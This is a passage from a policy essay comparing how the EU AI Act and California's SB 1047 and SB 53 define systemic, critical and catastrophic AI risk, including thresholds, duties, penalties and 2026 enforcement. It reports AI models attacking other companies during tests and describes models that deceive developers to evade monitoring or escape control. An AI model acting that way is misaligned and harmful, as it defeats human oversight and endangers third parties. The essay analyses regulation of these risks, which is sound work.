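The recital's final example comes closest to the financial meaning of the term. It describes a "chain reaction" with considerable negative effects "that could affect up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. The words "up to" make the city an upper example, so smaller effects can also qualify. Extinction would exceed that example, but the list is open ("include, but are not limited to"), so a danger to all of humanity can still be a systemic risk, though the European term has no separate class for it.

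Uuk and colleagues examined how many kinds of harm "systemic risk" could cover. They searched academic databases for that phrase and others, such as "existential risk" and "societal harm", screened 1,781 documents and selected 86. From these they drew 13 categories, including loss of control, discrimination, environmental damage, concentrated power, warfare and harm to animals. They recorded what scholars had called large-scale risks without judging whether any were plausible, so the categories show the breadth of the literature but offer little guidance on which risks a regulator should worry about.

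They also concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. That description fits a decline in public trust better than a nerve gas attack, which would be sudden and might have one culprit. The European definition can cover both because it does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, uses "systemic" differently from the AI Act. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are broad effects on society such as disruption of the labor market. In the report, a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon is malicious use, and a model that escapes human control is a malfunction. Both can be systemic risks under the Act. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the report, but under the Act someone would still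 have to show that it was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### From computing power to legal duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model can qualify even if the company has not caused or predicted any particular harm.

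By a common rule of thumb, this total is about six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of word fragments in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion word fragments, that is 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^25. A developer can calculate this before training begins.

According to Carey, about 25 models were above the threshold in 2025, all from private companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. The text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

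The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

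According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the provider to base its case on the model's capabilities. An inefficiently trained model that performs poorly would be a good candidate. A highly capable model with excellent safeguards probably would not, because the safeguards don't make it less capable.

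The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It bases this decision on criteria such as the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. After six months, the provider may request a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the upper tier.

Article 55 gives providers four main duties. RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reprints the first two, which are to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level". Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

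The word "systemic" has its legal effect in the second duty. The company must search for systemic risks because its model is capable, and what it finds determines which safeguards it needs. The companies' own frameworks also use a capability threshold as a proxy for the size of the harm, but each company picks dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, while the European presumption does not depend on any dangerous capability.

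Deaths become relevant at a later stage, when the Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as the death of a person, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. One death is enough, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The European threshold, however, helps determine when a company must report an event and does not affect whether its model is in the upper tier.

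Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The same ceiling applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing the Commission access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

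### The Code of Practice picks four risks

The Act requires some companies to look for every systemic risk in Europe, but it left guidance on where to begin to a code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, and more than a thousand interested parties, including the companies it would apply to, took part in the consultation. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the code's three chapters as transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

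Signatories must always assess four risks:

- Misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.
- Cyber offence, meaning that the model helps with attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

Companies also have to consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. A company cannot avoid assessing the four listed risks by arguing that they fail one of the conditions in Article 3(65). Other risks need a full assessment only if they meet those conditions, and the company makes the initial judgment about whether they do.

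Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in another way that it obeys the law. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The mandatory list is much shorter than the one in Recital 110, and the main risk it leaves out is discrimination. Karathanasis examined a taxonomy from the drafting process that still listed discrimination alongside cyber offences and loss of control. The later draft that Carey discusses moved risks to fundamental rights to a section on "other types of risk for potential consideration". Of the four mandatory risks, only harmful manipulation directly addresses the recital's concern for democracy.

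Carey objects to the move and blames the drafting process. In Carey's view, developers have most of the technical expertise, so risks were chosen for the code because engineers can quantify and model them, rather than because they matter most. A laboratory can test whether a model gives correct instructions for making a toxin, but it is harder to measure how a model will affect equality across 27 countries.

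Judging by the final code, the drafters responded by keeping the short list and requiring signatories to consider the remaining risks as well. The definition gives them a fairly good argument, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which makes ordinary discrimination a weaker candidate than help with a biological weapon. Other parts of the AI Act already cover hiring programs. But this doesn't settle the matter, because Recital 110 names "harmful bias and discrimination" as a danger to communities and societies. Manipulation stayed on the list even though it is also hard to measure.

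The second and third drafts also added factors for judging how systemic a risk is: how fast it escalates, whether it cascades from one system to another, whether it is reversible, and whether it harms some groups more than others. Cascading is part of what "systemic risk" originally meant in banking. Irreversibility resembles the permanent loss in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but in the drafts it is only one factor among several.

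Karathanasis worries that providers will exploit what remains unclear. A company could admit that a danger is significant but deny that it is "systemic" or fits any category in the code. The mandatory list makes such a denial harder for the four risks it names and perhaps easier for others, since a company can point out that the drafters considered discrimination and left it off the list.

### Circular or merely relative?

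Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities "recursive" because it measures the most advanced models against themselves. He argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about AI's dangers into law instead of resolving it, and that the term "systemic risk" stands in for not knowing what these models will do.

The November draft supports him on the last point. It justified the upper tier on the grounds that a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases the model. The negotiators removed this statement about ignorance from the final definitions.

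The charge of circularity is less convincing, because the definitions ultimately rest on what the best existing models can do, which evaluators can observe and compare with a new model. However, the definition is relative. Suppose one of the best models of 2025 could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and by 2028 many models surpass it. On a literal reading, the older model no longer has high-impact capabilities, although it can still help make the same virus. The fixed computing threshold prevents this as long as the Commission leaves it unchanged, since the amount of computing used to train the model does not shrink. If the Commission raises the threshold to follow the frontier, the older model could no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

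A smaller model with high-impact capabilities meets the first condition of Article 51, and the Commission can designate others. Carey therefore goes too far when he says that the threshold wrongly treats smaller models as free of systemic risk. In practice, though, a number that a company can calculate will be easier to enforce than a comparison of capabilities, so dangerous models below the threshold may well escape notice. He is also right that developers can improve a model's performance by using more computation while it is answering, which the training total does not include.

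His more serious complaint is about who decides. The legislature chose an open term, the code's drafters filled it in with the companies' help, and each company then assesses its own model. Carey adds that the Act pays too little attention to finished systems. A company that builds a system on someone else's model has few duties beyond transparency unless the use is high-risk, although many harms will appear only in the finished system.

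The case for an open term is that nobody could have written a good closed list in 2023. Carey himself recounts, from work by King and Thornhill, how the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets to protect small fish. Scientists later questioned whether catching large fish was any better, since those fish were the most likely to produce large offspring. He uses the story to show that laws based on unsettled science share its uncertainty, but it also shows that a rule can be precise and still wrong. A list of AI dangers from April 2021 would hardly have included hundreds of agents breaking into another company during a test.

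A threshold based on the number of deaths would have been clearer, but it would have missed the damage to elections and rights that European lawmakers wanted to cover. In its questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, which is readable but no more exact than the law.

The flexible definition of "systemic" causes more difficulty in punishing companies than in telling them when to assess their models. A company knows from its computing records that it must assess its model. But to fine the company for overlooking a risk outside the four in the code, the Commission would have to show that the risk met every condition of Article 3(65), including the market impact and the link to high-impact capabilities, and the company's lawyers could contest each condition.

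### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received the first set and about 20 the second,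 according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission was soon asking about real events, after OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes him as adding that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would hurt a large company far more than most fines. In October, Euronews covered the affair under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

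Virkkunen said that the present risks were mainly in cybersecurity, and that biological weapons and terrorists' access to advanced models might become a problem later. In remarks reported by cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that the industry's warnings that AI might wipe out humanity could be part of its marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

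On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. That is a problem for the AI Act, which relies on providers to find and report the risks of their own models.

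The incidents also raise a legal difficulty, because some of the models were unreleased. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model, wording missing from the November 2023 draft. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duty to the development of any model that the company later sells. A model that a company only uses internally might then fall outside the rules, however capable it is.

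Press reports and legal commentary up to early December 2026 describe requests and warnings under these rules, but no fine, recall or formal proceedings against a model provider. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. In November the AI Office was still analyzing the companies' replies to its August questions.

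## Catastrophic risk in California law

California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which used the term "critical harm". SB 1047 would have required AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to explain what they are doing about the risk.

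### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

The first version of SB 1047, from February 2024, used the term "hazardous capability" for a model's ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. These harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; at least $500 million in damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other threats of comparable severity.

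Later versions replaced this with "critical harm", which described the harm itself rather than a model's ability to enable it. The first version had counted only financial damage from cyberattacks and from crimes a model committed autonomously, but later versions also counted mass casualties from either. The bill never specified how many casualties were "mass casualties". If a gas attack killed 15 people, a court would have had to decide whether that was enough.

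The duty became less strict as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024 this became a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A developer could meet that standard by taking the precautions a careful company would take, even if a disaster followed.

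*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, summarizes the vetoed bill, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have updated the rules.

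The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offense, and 30% for later ones. A death, an injury, property damage, theft or an imminent risk to public safety could be enough to incur it. "Critical harm" determined what a developer had to guard against, but a much smaller harm could expose the developer to a heavy fine.

### Power grids and existential risk

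Wiener presented SB 1047 as a response to practical dangers, arguing that attacks on power grids and the making of chemical weapons were not science fiction. Some opponents treated the bill as if it were about the end of humanity. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had not signed the 2023 extinction statement, complained that efforts to regulate AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk, which he blamed on a few think tanks.

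The bill's wording gives little support to that complaint. A person could think extinction from AI is impossible and still believe that a model might help someone black out a region and do $500 million in damage. The opponents had some reason to connect the bill with extinction, since one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

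Wiener's chemical example had a different weakness. The committee later cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Somebody would still have had to make and release them, but the danger was clearly more than fiction. However, the system was specialized, and SB 1047 covered only models with enormous training costs.

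### What Newsom accepted and rejected

In his veto message, Newsom accepted Wiener's basic argument. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," he wrote. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He also rejected the view that California had no role in national security, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

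Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047's scope and evidence rather than its definition of critical harm. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI capabilities were developing.

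The drug experiment supports the first objection. The second is less convincing for the harms that SB 1047 covered. A person planning a nerve gas attack can consult a chatbot at home, so a law based on where businesses deploy AI would probably not cover that use. Newsom's approach is better suited to AI in hiring or medicine, where a wrong decision harms the person it concerns.

### The Working Group looks for evidence

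After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to produce the analysis he had asked for. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. It published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025.

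The group advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. A chatbot adds little risk by repeating a recipe that a terrorist can find in a minute with a search engine, but it may add a lot if it can correct the terrorist's mistakes in the laboratory.

Some of the group's evidence came from the companies' safety tests. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and expected them to cross that threshold soon. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. This evidence was closer to a trajectory analysis than anything in the debate over extinction, though the companies were measuring and making predictions about their own products.

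The group therefore focused its recommendations on getting information out of the companies. It noted that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It recommended public reporting on risks and safeguards, a system for reporting incidents, whistleblower protections and independent third-party assessments. The report endorsed no particular bill, but Wiener built SB 53 around it.

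### How SB 53 arrived at 50 people

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a narrower bill. The California news organization CalMatters collects the bill's versions and analyses on its page *SB 53* (2025). The early drafts dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. They used a third term, "critical risk", for a foreseeable and material risk that a model "will result in" death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

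In July Wiener added the duties to publish safety information and renamed the risk "catastrophic". The numerical thresholds stayed the same, but the required causal link became looser, because the model now had only to "materially contribute" to the harm. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, noticed that the stronger word had not raised the threshold and wrote that "the underlying problem persists".

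The definition changed again before the final vote:

| | Version of 8 July 2025 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | more than 100 | more than 50 |
| Kind of event | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | the model conducts the attack or assists in it | the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
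| Other crimes | "limited human intervention" | no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Exclusions | none | three |
| Legislative finding | "growing evidence" of possible catastrophic risks | "concern" about them |

The cut from 100 to 50 widened the definition, while most of the other changes narrowed it. The cut was among the amendments attached to the July analysis, but the main text of that analysis still used 100, and in it the committee praised the "high threshold" for capturing "only the most dire situations". The committee explained many of the amendments at length, including new rules on audits, revenue and incident reports, but gave no reason for lowering the number.

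The next analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025), uses a casualty threshold of 50 throughout. It lists the significant ways Wiener had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. The lower threshold is not on that list, as one would expect, because it broadens the bill, and the analysis does not explain the change elsewhere. Someone may have given a reason at a hearing, but neither written analysis records one.

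The wording of the finding in the last row of the table changed in stages. According to the bill's sponsors, the Working Group had written that some risks have "unclear but growing evidence". Wiener's statement to the committee and the July bill both mentioned "growing evidence" but dropped "unclear". The final Act refers only to "concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", so the legislature claimed less than its experts had. Because findings create no duties, the bill's supporters lost little by softening the wording.

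### Reading the definition

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, sets many conditions for a risk to count as catastrophic.

The Act first requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material". These words make likelihood relevant, but the Act defines neither. A risk is normally foreseeable if a sensible company in the same position could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to matter. A one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths could be foreseeable without being material, but the Act doesn't set a probability at which a risk becomes material.

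The risk must come from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to others. Because development, storage and use are listed separately, the definition of catastrophic risk clearly covers models that a company keeps to itself. The European rules are less clear on this point.

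The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but does not have to be its only cause. A terrorist group that releases a toxin is responsible for the deaths, but a model that provided instructions for making the toxin may still have contributed materially.

The casualty threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that blinded 51 people and killed nobody would reach it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left this out when it summarized catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The property damage threshold covers intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares. If hackers did $300 million in damage to a company and its market value fell by $2 billion, only the $300 million would count.

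All the harm must arise from "a single incident". Ten thefts of $200 million each could have counted as one scheme worth $2 billion under the July wording, but under the final wording a company could argue that they were ten separate incidents, each well below the threshold. The Act does not specify where one incident ends and the next begins, so it is also unclear whether an epidemic with several outbreaks would count as one incident.

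The model must also do one of three things during the incident:

- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The requirement about human oversight considerably narrows the coverage of cyberattacks. If a hacker directs a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, a person is supervising the model, so the attack does not seem to fit the second category. The July version would have covered it because the model assisted. So one of Wiener's main examples in 2024 falls outside the 2025 definition unless the model acts largely by itself or escapes someone's control. For weapons, by contrast, the Act covers a model that only helps a person.

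Finally, the Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This puts the Working Group's idea of marginal risk into law. Because the other source cannot be a foundation model, a company cannot excuse its model by arguing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

The committee cites an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that shows how hard the exclusion may be to apply. Within an hour, students using chatbots had identified four potential pandemic pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to make them and which DNA suppliers might not check orders. Much of this information may have been available in scattered publications. The committee argues that a search engine can only point someone to such information, while a frontier model can combine it and guide the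 user through the work. On that view, a tailored plan is not "substantially similar" to the scattered publications, but a company's lawyers could argue that it is.

The second exclusion covers lawful federal government activity, so a model's part in a lawful military operation would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people died. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds almost nothing, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

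### The duties that use the term

Most of the Act's safety duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Some apply to every frontier developer, meaning any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. Others apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Duty | Who has it | Where "catastrophic risk" comes in |
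|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | large developers | the framework describes the company's thresholds and safeguards for these risks |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | all, in a shorter form for smaller ones | large developers summarize their assessments of these risks |
| Send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | large developers | the summaries cover these risks from models in internal use |
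| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | all | one kind of incident is harm from such a risk |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | all | the ban covers statements about these risks and their management |
| Protect whistleblowers | all | employees may report serious dangers that result from such a risk |

A smaller developer's transparency report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company, but it doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk. Large developers can redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

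Two kinds of critical safety incident have a much lower threshold than catastrophic risk. A company must report even one death or injury if it results from losing control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

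A fourth kind of incident requires no injury. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights, however, is reportable under the Act only if someone has been hurt, and by then it may be too late to recover the weights. The July version would have required a report of any theft.

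The whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk, which covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below 10^26 FLOP. But an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" linked to a catastrophic risk. The special protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Wiener removed contractors from it in September, so it does not cover outside testers, who might be among the first to notice a danger.

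A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its duties to publish and report, makes a prohibited statement or fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. For the smallest large developers, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no such fine for smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

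The committee's July amendments made "catastrophic risk" a factor in the size of the penalty. A harmless, unknowing violation would have carried a penalty of at most $10,000. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would have carried a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million after that. The final Act says only that the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

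### From preventing a harm to describing a risk

SB 1047 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a company can test a model, conclude that it poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model anyway, if the company's own framework allows it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this approach "very light-touch" and acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

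The change made the definition easier for companies to accept. Ambiguity in a term can prevent a product launch if the term determines whether the product is lawful, but a cautious company can resolve ambiguity about what a report must discuss by discussing more. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that, in its view, had "plagued" SB 1047.

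The Act still has some power over a company's conduct, because a large developer must "comply with" the framework it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, breaking that promise can lead to a fine. Voluntary commitments like those companies made in Seoul can thus become legally binding once a company puts them in its California framework.

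But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. That would address one complaint about the voluntary frameworks, that companies change important terms without explaining why. A company could still weaken a promise, as Anthropic did in its own policy in February 2026, as long as it gave its reasons. The fine may even encourage vague promises, since they are harder to violate.

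SB 1047 included a duty of reasonable care. SB 53 mentions the idea in its findings, where the legislature states that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but this statement imposes no duty and carries no penalty.

SB 53 is a disclosure law, but it leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so a person injured by a model could still sue under ordinary negligence law. The company's published assessments might help the person prove that the company had foreseen the danger, so SB 53 could indirectly make such cases easier to win. A company aware of this may write its assessments more guardedly.

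### Is the definition too vague, or the number arbitrary?

In a letter, Chamber of Progress called the July definition "vague and overreaching". The group said the bill lacked objective thresholds and that companies might be investigated for what a model could enable rather than for what it had demonstrably done. Parts of the letter do not match the bill. The group objected to the words "materially likely", which do not appear in the July definition, and to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047.

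The complaint about vagueness is stronger for likelihood than for harm. The Act sets objective thresholds for harm, fifty people and $1 billion, but none for how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk is "material". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar point about whistleblowers, arguing that people would disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger", especially in research, where experts often disagree about risk. The practical damage is limited because most of the duties are to assess and disclose, and the Act excuses company statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

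Nobody has publicly justified the number 50. The same committee analysis called 100 a high threshold and reduced it to 50 in an attachment. Even an unexplained number is easier to apply than "mass casualties". The choice also matters less under a disclosure law than it would have under SB 1047, because the number probably has little effect on how companies test their models, as OpenAI's two frameworks suggest. It would matter more if a legislature later used the same definition to ban models or impose liability.

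California has no regular procedure for revising the number in its definition of catastrophic risk. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the Act does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Harms that build up slowly

The committee's account of AI's dangers is much broader than the definition it approved. The committee discusses propaganda, biased systems, lost jobs, threats to democracy and the concentration of power in a few companies. None of these is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless it leads, through one of the listed kinds of conduct, to enough deaths, injuries or property damage in a single incident. A model that gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people could contribute to far more than 50 deaths without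 the harm meeting the definition.

Supporters can reply that each item on the list used to require an expert, so the law concentrates on what frontier models add. This reply works well for weapons and hacking but is weaker for persuasion, since the committee itself cites studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans. A better defense is that a single incident is definite enough for the company to assess and the state to investigate, while a gradual loss of jobs or trust would be hard to attribute to one model. SB 53 does not prevent the state from passing other laws to address those harms.

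The committee also cited the 2023 extinction statement as evidence that losing control of AI is dangerous. It wrote that loss of control was one of the concerns that led several hundred experts to sign, although the statement does not say how AI might cause extinction. Extinction would exceed the Act's threshold of 50 deaths, but the Act does not treat it as a separate category. A company may therefore assess the risk of extinction under the same heading of the same report as the risk that its model kills 51 people.

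### No standard for acceptable risk

The most serious objection is that the Act never states how much catastrophic risk is too much. Companies must set their own thresholds and describe their own safeguards. The 8 July version would have required a company to publish its reasons for releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk. The final Act requires only summaries of the assessments, their results, outsiders' role and other steps taken under the framework.

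The committee had also wanted independent auditors to check every year from 2030 whether large developers were following their own protocols. It compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener dropped the audits in September to satisfy opponents, although the Working Group had called third-party assessment essential. The Act only partly follows the group's "trust but verify" approach, because the state can punish false statements but has no regular way to discover them apart from whistleblowers.

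Anthropic gave the best reply in its letter of support, arguing that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If every large company must disclose its assessments, none gains much by staying silent. But a disclosure requirement does less to protect safety itself, because companies can still compete by lowering the standards they publish. Legislators may also have had good reason to wait before setting a standard, since they would have had to choose an acceptable probability of mass death with little evidence about how likely such an event was.

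The trade groups also objected to the Act's scope, noting that small companies can develop powerful models and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The Working Group's report offered support for this objection, calling general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable". Newsom had raised much the same problem in his veto, yet he signed a law that still uses 10^26 FLOP and adds a revenue threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this might require another law. SB 53 no longer dictates how companies must build their models, which mostly addresses Newsom's objection to stringent standards but not his concern about dangerous small models.

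### What the public will learn in 2027

The Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law. A company could therefore have reported a critical safety incident in 2026 without the public finding out. Officials can pass incident and whistleblower reports to other agencies, the legislature or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security.

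Three sets of official reports are due to begin in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarize the incidents it has reviewed, the Attorney General will summarize whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology will recommend which models and companies the law should cover. The first two will be anonymized and aggregated. They may show how often companies believe a catastrophic risk has caused harm, but readers will not be able to compare a particular company's published framework with the incidents it reported.

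## The spread of California's definition to New York, Illinois and Congress

Within ten months of SB 53, New York and Illinois had adopted its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and six members of Congress had put a version of it into a federal bill. All three texts kept the threshold of 50 people. California requires a company to describe its catastrophic risks, and under the federal bill the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model because of such a risk.

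### The "serious risk" of 2023

The federal government had earlier used a different term. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". Its three examples were helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

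The order did not define a "serious" risk by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. It did not need to, because the duty to report depended on computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more exact technical test, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

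Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Parts of it survive in SB 53, which also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and lists three kinds of dangerous conduct that closely resemble the order's three examples. California's main change was to replace "serious" with a number of casualties and a dollar amount.

### New York gives up "critical harm"

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The New York bill used "critical harm", the term from California's vetoed SB 1047. The table compares the version passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the text that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

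| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | critical harm | catastrophic risk |
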